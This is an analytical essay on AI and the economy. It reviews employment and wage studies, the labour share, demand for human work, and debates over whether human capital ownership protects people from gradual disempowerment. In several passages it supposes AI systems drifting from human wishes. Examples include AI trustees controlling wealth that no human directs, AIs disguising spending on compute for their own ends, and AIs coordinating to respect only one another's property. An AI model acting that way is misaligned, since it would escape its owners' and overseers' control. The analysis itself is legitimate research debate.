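*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence on employment. It uses ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could help with. It found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The newest figures, from Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, are weaker. In July, employment in highly exposed occupations was only 0.1% higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed.

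Young workers have done much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and they changed base pay little. The losses are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their work.

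Critics soon offered explanations other than AI. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports, while others blamed over-hiring by technology companies or remote work. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and adjust for interest rates and remote work, but adjusting for education weakens the result more. Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs halves the difference to about 9 points. Adding interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically significant. Perhaps something other than AI is hurting young graduates, or perhaps AI is hurting them because it can reproduce what they learned at university. The payroll records can't show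 which explanation is right, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Humlum and Vestergaard could test the cause more directly because they knew which people and workplaces had adopted chatbots. They linked their survey to official Danish records and compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after ChatGPT appeared. The effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. Young workers in exposed occupations were doing worse in Denmark too, but firms that had adopted chatbots weren't driving the decline.

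That is the best evidence against blaming AI for the lack of entry-level jobs, but it is already dated. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the American gap kept widening for another year and a half. Comparisons between firms can also understate AI's effect, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. A company that hires fewer graduates because it expects to use AI soon is counted as a non-adopter, which shrinks the measured difference between adopters and non-adopters.

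The evidence on pay is less consistent. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of the tasks people use the AI assistant Claude for. They found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, mostly among low earners. This would mean that employers keep their staff but pay them less than they otherwise would. Edlich and Slok work for the asset manager Apollo, and their estimate for service workers, a 24.3% decline, seems too large for AI alone to explain. The payroll study found nearly the opposite, that employers changed the number of jobs but not base pay. It deserves more weight because its data are far more detailed.

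A small survey seems to give the skeptics only limited support. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon asked 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026 how AI had affected them. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% (roughly 40 people) had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 6% (roughly 75) had got a job that didn't exist before AI, such as labelling data. But the survey would miss most of the harm that the payroll records suggest, because people who were never hired have no job loss to report.

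### Higher wages from a smaller share

Proponents of gradual disempowerment often treat a falling labour share as a sign that workers are losing out. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that it can go together with rising wages. The average hourly wage is

w = λ × (Y/L),

where λ is the labour share and Y/L is output per hour of work. If an hour of work yields $100 and workers receive 60% of it, they earn $60. If automation raises the yield to $130 and cuts their share to 50%, they earn $65.

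Too small a share of income would hurt workers, since at 0% they would earn nothing. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy where doubling both labour and capital doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that labour's actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other rich countries, so a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve. The American share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. They calculate that the decline in labour's share accounts for about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

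The proof is sound, but the estimates assume a particular equation for how labour and capital combine, and that companies compete. Autor and Kausik acknowledge that wages also fall if companies use market power to reduce labour's share of income. The American figures also end before generative AI became common. Still, the result gives historical support to Albrecht and Restrepo's point about the future, that workers needn't get poorer when their share of income falls.

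The proponents can also cite this result, because workers could get richer while a growing share of the economy's income goes to other people. Autor and Kausik worry about what this would do to politics if workers own little capital. They too point to countries that live on oil and minerals, but note an exception in Norway, a democracy that invests its oil profits in a fund for its citizens.

### Do employers need workers any less?

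Workers' leverage depends on what employers would lose in a general walkout. Job counts and the labour share don't measure that loss. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between labour and capital when their relative price changes, comes closer. In Autor and Kausik's equation, an elasticity above 1 means that machines could keep producing without any workers. If it is 1 or less, output falls to zero without workers, as long as some tasks still need people. They estimate it at 0.92 for the United States and about 0.72 for the other eleven countries, although the margin of error for the second figure extends above 1. If the US estimate is right, American employers could not have done without workers in the decades up to 2019.

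That supports the skeptics' view of the past, but it is a fragile basis for a forecast. Other studies put the elasticity anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and all of them infer the effects of a total walkout from much smaller changes. If the American elasticity rose above 1 and stayed there, that would be a better warning of lost leverage than a rise in unemployment.

The gap in hiring could reduce workers' leverage more slowly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experienced workers are keeping their jobs because they have tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and which is harder for AI to reproduce than textbook knowledge. But people acquire it by starting as juniors. If employers keep hiring fewer juniors, experienced workers will become scarcer, which should strengthen their position for some years but would also give employers a stronger reason to automate their work. Meanwhile,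 the young people who were never hired lack this leverage because they have no work to withhold.

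## Will people keep paying for what humans make and do?

Some jobs seem safe from better AI because the customer wants a person to do them. Computers overtook the best human chess players long ago, yet people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch programs, as Trammell points out in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). To someone who wants a human singer, nurse, priest or friend, a machine that does the same things is a different product. A skeptic can use cases like these to deny premise 1, that AI becomes competitive at most roles.

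The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes performers, craftspeople, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and clergy. A job can belong to it even if machines do most of the work. For example, software might handle a doctor's paperwork and prescriptions while patients pay extra for a human to explain the diagnosis and support them. Imas opens with Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company's chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes.

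### Why customers might insist on a person

People might want a human for reasons of status, relationship or accountability, and better AI threatens these to different degrees.

Status depends on having what others want and can't get. In experiments by Imas and Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others couldn't buy it. Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one, apparently because people assume that a machine can always make another. A better image generator wouldn't change that assumption. However, buyers can also get status from beachfront land, racehorses or a place on a list of the richest people. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated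 Markets* (2026) predicts that the high price of human work will eventually make buyers want it more, but concedes that nobody has systematically documented such demand.

A relationship is with a particular person, such as an old friend or a therapist who has known a patient for years. AI is a serious competitor because much of what people get from relationships is attention, and many want more of it than they get. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI companions to spread even where each conversation is worse than one with a person, because AI can supply unlimited patience and affection. They pointed to existing AI romantic partners and to people who described chatbots as close friends. But AI cannot give anyone the knowledge that another person chose to spend limited time on them, and it is unclear how many people would miss that if they felt well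 looked after.

Some patients, defendants and parents want somebody accountable, whom they can blame, sue or dismiss. This demand depends on law and custom as well as taste. If an AI company accepted liability and its systems made fewer mistakes than doctors, many patients would probably stop insisting on a doctor. But where the law requires a human signature, the job remains regardless of what patients think.

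### What people say and what they pay

Researchers can isolate people's preference for human work by giving them identical work under different labels. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans did this in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. People rated creative writing lower if they believed an AI had written or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced it. The experiments ran between March 2023 and June 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

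People may rate AI writing lower and still pay as much for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half believed the novelist Jason Brown had written it, and the others knew it was by an AI. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up, and how many minutes they would spend typing, to read the ending. Those who knew it was by an AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower but offered almost exactly as much money and time. Even the roughly 37% who said they would pay more for human writing did not.

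Skeptics can argue that this result may not hold in other settings. The readers were already halfway through the story and wanted to know how it ended. They also chose in private, where buying human work could not impress anyone.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a small market in which participants designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. Other people stated how much they would pay to play each game rather than the plain version it started from. For some games, an AI model wrote the instructions in a single attempt, without testing the result. In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones. Buyers also offered less for games by game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals than for the AI's, though these professionals had expected their games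 to get 17 cents more.

Telling buyers who had designed each game barely changed the AI's lead, which across the studies was 6.8 cents without labels and 6.0 cents with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the humans either. But an AI had written the code for every game, so Conlon and Schwardmann compared games directed by humans with games made without human involvement, and did not test whether buyers prefer handmade things. Buyers also played each game for only about a minute and never met its designer. The researchers accept that knowing the designer personally might matter more, and that their results may not extend to music or books, where a few stars earn most of the money.

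The experiments suggest that people will pay extra for a unique object by a human maker, but not for a file that anyone can copy. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that even the human-made print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies. This is bad news for illustrators and game designers, but better news for painters and live performers. The experiments don't cover teaching, nursing or worship, so they leave most of Imas's relational sector untested. He told Patel that economists lack data on how much people would pay to keep each part of a service human.

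### How a mild taste could dominate spending

A taste for human work could still support a large part of the economy if everything else became very cheap. In 1900 about 40% of American workers were in farming, compared with less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas expects the same to happen to whatever AI can make. He relies on research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such historical shifts to people wanting different things as they get richer, and the rest to changes in relative prices.

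Trammell's Forethought essay shows how far this could go. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people at most 1, so this is hardly a strong taste for humans. In a competitive market, prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit brings. If L stays at 1, human services take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Machine goods become so plentiful that their price falls faster than their quantity rises, and almost all the money goes to the one thing that is still scarce.

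Trammell nevertheless thinks this outcome unlikely, because the argument for it depends on nobody inventing anything new. By the same reasoning, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly all their income on singers. Instead, inventors came up with cars and smartphones. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6%. AI would speed up invention, so people may always have new machine-made things to want.

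Imas objects that singers are too narrow a comparison. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, and rich households spend disproportionately on these services. He claims only that labour's share of income will remain substantial, not that it will stay at its present level. But the 50 million figure is weak evidence that people prefer human workers, since most of these people have their jobs because no machine can yet do them. Trammell, commenting on the essay, added that the habits of today's rich show what people buy when they have more money and the same goods to choose from, not what they will buy once there are new goods.

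Patel also argued that only humans care whether a human made their coffee. When a barista spends her wages on machine-made goods, some of the money leaves the human economy, and machines building factories for other machines have no reason to spend it on human work. So the relational sector could grow every year and still shrink as a share of the whole economy. Whether this happens depends on how much of the machine economy serves human customers, and therefore on who owns it.

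### Can enough computing replace the human touch?

Restrepo's model assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including work that seems to need empathy. He argues that enough computing can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so in his equations a preference for humans only increases the compute needed to replace them. He imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and he doubts that many patients would insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical care because it lacked the human touch.

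The example of the sick child is persuasive because the parents want a cure, and the doctor is a means to it. It doesn't carry over to a funeral, a football match or a friendship, where the human is part of what people want. More computing has made chess programs stronger, but people still prefer to watch humans play. Therapy falls between these cases, since some patients want their anxiety to go away and others want somebody to understand them.

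Trammell's point about time is harder to answer, because it applies even if nothing can imitate a human. An evening spent listening to a human musician can't be spent on anything else. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may skip the concert even when the ticket is free, just as they already spend far more on films than on live theatre. Human performers could therefore lose most of their customers even if people still valued human company as much as they do now.

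### Who shapes what people want?

Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that people will lose the ability to steer culture once AI makes most of it, and less about artists' jobs. Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people with money will still dominate demand, even though AI may dominate supply. He accepts that some content will exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he argues that the people it exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. He adds that an ideology favouring human extinction would have to overcome strong instincts against dying.

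Kulveit answered that this argument treats consumers' preferences as coming from outside the market, when culture largely forms them, so whoever makes most of the culture shapes what people will later demand. He mentioned anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan, that influence right-wing discussion in the United States. In his view they even affect what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich as the people running them. Davidson found the point interesting but said that humans would own the AI systems producing culture. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf replied that humans also own today's clickbait businesses, which compete for attention whether or not the results are good for anyone.

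Another commenter offered the skeptics a better defence. The French court read Voltaire, even though he was hostile to it, because few writers were as witty. If AI makes wit abundant, even 1% of the spending on content might pay for pro-human work as engaging as anything from the other 99%, and readers who preferred it could choose it. That weakens the idea that whoever produces the most must win. But it also implies that courtiers with unlimited wit to choose from would have picked writers who flattered them. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average, which suggests that people may choose this way.

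Davidson's correction mechanism requires that people can see the harm and have a healthier group to copy. It should work fairly well against a product that ruins some users within a few years, but much less well against a slow change that affects nearly everyone, because almost nobody unaffected would be left for comparison. Kulveit is right that demand alone can't keep culture in human hands if supply shapes demand. But he hasn't shown that AI-made culture would push preferences against human interests rather than in many directions at once. That argument again depends on competition rewarding something harmful, and the most plausible candidate is capturing attention.

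### Income without leverage

Even if the optimists are right and human services take 99% of spending, as in Trammell's example when K is 10, those services would provide only about 6% of people's satisfaction. If every human worker went on strike, consumers would lose only that 6%, while the strikers would give up nearly all the income in the economy. A government could still buy the machine-made goods and services it needed for almost nothing, though it would lose revenue if it relied on taxing wages.

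Kulveit and colleagues compare this kind of future to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach wider audiences, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish with little influence.

Some relational workers would have more leverage than the example implies. A walkout by nurses or childcare workers would badly hurt families that refused to accept machines, and a rich owner who wanted human company would have to keep somebody content. But a companion's influence would depend on that one owner's taste, and the owner could replace any particular companion. Accountability gives workers stronger leverage, because a doctor or judge whose signature the law requires can refuse to sign.

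## If people own the capital, do they keep the power?

Capital, which includes machines, buildings, chips and companies, earns income for its owners, and for now they are all people or organizations run by people. A shareholder in a steelworks collects her dividend whether or not she could make steel. A skeptic can therefore accept that AI will do all the work and wages will vanish, and still deny premise 4, that explicit control cannot make up for lost leverage. On this view, people would keep steering the economy as its owners.

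### Davidson's case

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson takes the possible cases in turn. If AI systems can't earn or own anything, as is the law today, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Davidson doesn't see why competition would change this. A company may have to let its AI systems act without checking in, but it gains nothing by letting them keep the profits. An owner can stay competitive by telling her systems to make her as much money as they can and then not overseeing them at all.

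If AI systems do earn wages, Davidson expects competition to push those wages down. Anyone can run another copy of an AI for the price of its compute, so people will keep adding copies until the wage barely covers that price. The AI then has nothing left to save and can't build up wealth. If wages stay high anyway, governments can tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

The remaining problem is that owners may no longer understand the economy. Davidson thinks they won't need to, because aligned AI could invest for them as venture capitalists now invest for their clients.

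The step about wages is weaker than it looks. One commenter pointed out that companies also face competition, yet some make a profit, reinvest it and stay ahead because they are large. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall to the limit, though he expected them to come close. His reasoning holds for an AI that sells its labour alongside a million identical copies, but it doesn't cover one that runs a successful business and decides what happens to the profits.

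### What happened to the landowners

Beren Millidge had already rejected this line of thought in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), comparing humanity with the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held nearly all the capital and controlled politics. Factories, canals and railways needed huge investment, so landowners should have been well placed to own them. But within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force, in many countries peacefully.

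Millidge gives several reasons. Capital changed form, and knowing about farms was little help in judging a steel mill. Most of the growth went to new companies. Many of these began with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits, so they hardly needed the landowners' money. The landowners also couldn't charge an industrialist all that a site was worth to him, because they knew how much wheat it would yield but not what a factory on it would earn. Only the industrialist knew that, so he kept the difference.

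Kulveit's first reply to Davidson draws on this history. An index fund, which buys a little of every company on a list, is the obvious way to keep up with a changing economy, but the lists leave out the new private companies where growth is fastest. Davidson answered that he had in mind AI systems that choose investments, not just index funds. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf replied that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, no matter how good their advisers were.

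Another commenter asked why any of this would favour AI, since the rules that stop ordinary people from investing in private companies also stop AI systems. Davidson agreed and concluded that the rules would concentrate wealth among the people legally allowed to invest.

The same objection weakens Millidge's comparison. The landowners lost to industrialists, who were people and could own what they built. Humanity as a whole can lose the same way only if something other than people ends up controlling the new wealth. Millidge nearly concedes this. He writes that there is little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that act independently of human wishes, and expects them to arise through mistakes, hostile people, or companies gradually giving AI more autonomy to save money. He also thinks people could live far more richly than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards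 zero.

### How fast could a small loss grow?

People could lose control of wealth even if no AI legally owned it. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that rich families already use trusts to pass a fortune to their descendants while stopping them from spending it quickly. They add that AI systems may be much easier than people to bind to a fixed policy. If an AI trustee managed such a fund under rules nobody alive could change, and reinvested everything it earned, no human would direct the money even though the beneficiaries were human.

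Suppose that 0.1% of the world's wealth is in this position, and that it grows faster than the rest by a gap of g a year. After t years, the ratio of escaped wealth to the remainder is

(0.001 / 0.999) × e^(gt).

Escaped wealth makes up half of the total when this ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(999)/g years, or about 6.9/g.

| Growth gap | Years until escaped wealth is half of the total |
|---|---|
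| None | Never |
| 1 point a year | 691 |
| 5 points a year | 138 |
| 20 points a year | 35 |

The size of the initial loss matters much less than the gap. Even if 1% escapes instead of 0.1%, the same damage takes 92 years with a gap of 5 percentage points.

In a related calculation without a gap, Millidge argues that if existing owners lose even 1% of value to newcomers in each round of growth, their share shrinks geometrically. This is true, but the decline can be extremely slow. If 1% of new wealth goes to newcomers and everyone's holdings otherwise grow at the same rate, the owners' share falls by only one part in 200 each time the economy doubles. At 3% growth, it would take more than 3,000 years to halve. But Millidge thinks existing owners capture less than half of new value, and even at exactly half, their share would halve in under three doublings. The speed of the decline therefore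 depends on how much new value goes to newcomers, and the industrialists who gained as newcomers in the past could legally own property.

A lasting gap in growth is easier to imagine, because people spend money. If all capital earns 10% a year, and people spend half of their returns while the trust spends nothing, the trust's wealth grows 5 percentage points faster. Trammell and Patel expect that, if everyone has equally good advice, the people who persistently save most will pull ever further ahead, and the same arithmetic would favour a trust that never spends. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that equally good AI advisers would freeze today's shares of wealth by giving everyone the same rate of return, but that argument leaves out spending.

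An owner might give up control even if her AI is perfectly loyal. One author of the original paper suggested that people will accept bargains in which they stay rich for a century and their AI then takes over the estate. If such bargains bring faster growth now, rivals will have to accept similar ones to stay in business. Davidson replied that an owner could always hand control to an AI that represents her interests and so avoid the loss.

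The 5-point gap need not be permanent, though. It narrows if people become very rich, because they can then live well on a small share of their returns and reinvest the rest. In the example, a government could close the gap by taking half of the trust's annual return, since the trust would then grow at 5% like everyone else's wealth. But the government would have to find the escaped wealth and keep taxing it for as long as the gap would otherwise last.

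### Owners who decide nothing

Kulveit's example of the British tax office, which collects revenue in the king's name, also applies to shareholders. They can receive income while other people, or machines, decide how it is earned and used. Millidge thinks shareholders may lose control in this way long before AI holds most of the wealth. Investors who own a little of everything have little reason to study any one company, and managers know far more about it than they do, so ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses. Companies run by AI would be faster and harder to understand.

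AI could also help the owners. A small shareholder can't read every contract and internal memo of a company in which she holds $500 of stock, but an AI working for her could, and it could share its findings with the AIs of a million other shareholders. Davidson thinks such help would fail only if the AIs were fairly egregiously misaligned. But it would also require a law giving shareholders' AIs access to the documents, and managers have strong reasons to oppose such a law.

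Shareholders also have no equivalent of a strike. Workers can withdraw their labour, but a shareholder who sells only passes her shares to somebody else, and the machines keep running. Her leverage is limited to what company law and the courts allow. The skeptics' argument therefore relies on the state, instead of the labour market, to preserve people's power.

### Which people own it?

Davidson acknowledges that his argument points towards a strong concentration of economic power, and claims only that some humans would hold it. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest tenth of the world's population owns three-quarters of its wealth, while the poorer half owns 2%. The top 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorer half.

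In the United States, the number of people who own shares is a misleading guide to how evenly those shares are distributed. Gallup's *What Percentage of Americans Own Stock?* (2025) found that 62% of Americans reported owning some, including through funds and retirement accounts. The figure fell to 58% in April 2026, according to The Motley Fool. But the poorer half of households held 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The 1.1% figure includes shares in private corporations as well as listed ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*.

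If all income came from shares and nobody redistributed any, the average person in that half would receive 2.2% of the national average income (1.1 ÷ 50). The economy would have to grow about 45-fold before she earned what the average American earns today. That growth wouldn't increase her share of the votes at shareholders' meetings, because votes are allocated by the number of shares each person owns.

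The AI boom has so far increased this concentration. Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Rich households hold more of their wealth in shares and so gained most. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the top 1% held 31.7% of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90%.

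### Why fortunes might stop correcting themselves

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make the concentration of wealth much worse. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates through the generations unless wars, wasteful heirs or strong redistribution interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because labour and capital had to be used together. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer. As rich families accumulated hammers, each hammer earned less and the people who could swing one earned more, so capital's share of income didn't keep rising. Once machines can work without people, another robot is useful however many there already are, so this correction stops.

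Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But poorer Americans hold a different mix, with about half their wealth in their homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to building robots or running data centres. Its land isn't worth much either, since the price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. For shares, Trammell and Patel put the coefficient well above 0.9.

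The rich may also earn better returns. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this rise to the growing value of secret technology, which small investors can't assess and companies don't want to publish. In a very unequal world, companies would have even less reason to list their shares, because ordinary savers would have little to invest.

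Founding a company has been the main way for newcomers to overtake people with inherited wealth. That route closes when the entrepreneur is an AI that somebody owns as capital. Inheritance then almost entirely determines who is rich, and a family that spends its fortune can never earn it back. Poor countries have caught up by importing machines and employing underused workers to work with them, and they would lose that route too.

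### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that Trammell and Patel jump from a plausible claim, that capital's share of income could rise a long way, to an extreme one, that it would approach 100%. For that to happen while labour is still worth something, capital must grow without limit. People will keep adding to it only while the return covers both the value that existing machines lose and the reward that savers want for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year because better models replace it, and savers want 3%, the next machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls short, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

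Albrecht is right that nobody has shown returns would stay high forever, especially if land or energy runs short. But his point about obsolescence is partly self-defeating. Last year's chip loses value because this year's does more for the same money, so each dollar saved buys more computing power. Earning 33% of the price becomes much easier as the price per unit of computing falls.

Even if capital's share of national income stopped at 80%, as in Albrecht's middle scenario, workers wouldn't regain their leverage. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in that scenario is above 1, so machines could keep producing through a general walkout.

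### Can governments tax the machines?

Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. In one way redistribution would become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. But capital would become harder to keep in one country. Suppose one of two countries raises its tax, and an investor with equal holdings in both puts all new investment into the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after around a decade, but at 100% this would take a year. The low-tax country might then outgrow the rest of the world and become too strong for anyone to sanction.

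Albrecht argues that taxing capital causes problems even without tax havens, because savers who dislike the after-tax return can spend their money instead of investing it. Fewer machines then get built, and wages fall as long as people still work alongside machines. The fast accumulation of capital that makes Trammell and Patel worry about inequality also makes the tax easy to escape. But Albrecht's analysis is about wages, and a government could give the tax revenue to the workers whose wages fell. Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital* and adds that in such a rich economy, a very small tax would keep everyone in comfort. He thinks major powers could stop capital from leaving if they wanted to, but he doubts whether voters' wishes would still matter.

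Davidson proposes taxing AI systems on their own income, but a commenter on his essay expected them to form companies and blur the line between consumption and investment. An AI that wanted computing power for its own purposes could record it as a business expense. Davidson called this a distinctive way for the economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer, and noted that it would work even if they earned no wages. A consumption tax would be no better at catching such spending. Trammell and Patel note that a flat consumption tax doesn't discourage saving, but Mowshowitz objects that taxes on things such as housing and health care fall on people and not on AI. In the earlier example, those taxes would widen the growth gap.

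### What keeps property safe?

Kulveit's second reply to Davidson was that ownership depends on a state to enforce it. He writes in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that a property right is often a row in a database, maintained by a government or company and ultimately backed by the state's power. People who live on returns from capital or on taxes depend on the state more than they did as workers. Davidson asked why, since everyone already depends completely on the state to protect property. The commenter replying for Kulveit answered that wages are a fallback, so someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might.

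That answer is convincing about the damage a failure would do, but it doesn't show that a failure is more likely. To show that, the proponents need their broader claim that states look after people partly because they need them. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* adds that AI that replaces labour would also entrench those who already hold power. Mowshowitz thinks it's unwise to expect today's property claims to survive such a change.

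Assadi gives the most careful defence of property in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution, and they would win a war. He thinks the main reason is that every other owner would then fear being next and stop investing. Soviet Russia tried to abolish private trade between 1918 and 1921, but Lenin retreated as the economy collapsed. If AI systems owned property too, Assadi argues, they would have the same reason to leave human owners alone. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says this holds even if people are "pure rentiers" whose labour no AI wants to hire.

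Assadi also lists the ways it could fail. A single AI that overtook everyone would have no other owners to reassure, but he sees only a 5–10% chance of the runaway self-improvement that might produce one. AI systems might also coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rules, or agree to respect only one another's property. He thinks both unlikely if many kinds of AI join the economy gradually and work in mixed organisations with people, because AIs and people would not then form two clearly separate sides. Owners can already differ vastly in sophistication without the stronger robbing the weaker, as with Amazon and a man who sells ice cream on the beach.

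Assadi's own history includes a troubling counterexample, in which the American government broke its treaties with the Cherokees in the 1830s and took their land. He stresses the costs, since other tribes stopped trusting American promises. But white Americans did not conclude that they would lose their own farms too, and they kept investing. Owners can tolerate the seizure of a group's property if they feel sure that they don't belong to that group. The distinction between people and AI systems could be at least as clear as the one between Cherokees and white Americans.

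Letting AI systems own property, as Assadi proposes, makes theft less likely, but it also makes the growth gap more dangerous because wealth can then pass legally from humans to AI. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with all the capital even if nobody ever robs a human. A skeptic who wants to keep Davidson's first case, in which AI owns nothing, therefore can't also rely on Assadi's protection against theft.

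### Giving people control as well as income

To make people less dependent on yearly handouts, Davidson suggests that a government could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them draw only the returns. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare such schemes by how much control of the capital they give. A basic income gives people cash, but they can influence how the machines are taxed and regulated only by voting for politicians. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder. Under "universal basic capital", people own the shares themselves, so they can vote at company meetings and still collect dividends if the company moves abroad.

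These differences matter if transfers might stop. Trammell and Ho think that worry may be too fatalistic, given how much rich countries already pay to the elderly and disabled, but those transfers have never been tested in a country where hardly anyone worked. For people who want a firmer guarantee, Trammell and Ho describe an extreme version in which every citizen owns valuable equipment with a kill switch that lets her shut it down or even destroy it. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and would carry immense risks if done badly. But it would let owners withhold what they own, which shareholders can't do. As in a strike, whoever used the switch would lose her own income first, and shutting down one machine would have little effect, so it would work only if a great many people acted together.

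## Does slow adoption leave people in control, as the normal-technology view holds?

The normal-technology view concerns the decades before AI can do nearly everything, whereas arguments about wages and ownership mostly concern the economy after that point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and restated it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will have major effects, as electricity and the internet did, at a similar pace, and that people can and should stay in control of it as a tool.

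### From the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Developers build it into applications, which people and firms then start using. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, is complete only once organisations, habits and laws have changed to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and most benefits and harms arrive only when people use AI.

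Electricity is the normal-technology view's main example of slow adoption. Factory owners gained little from it at first, and its effect on productivity was hard to find for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

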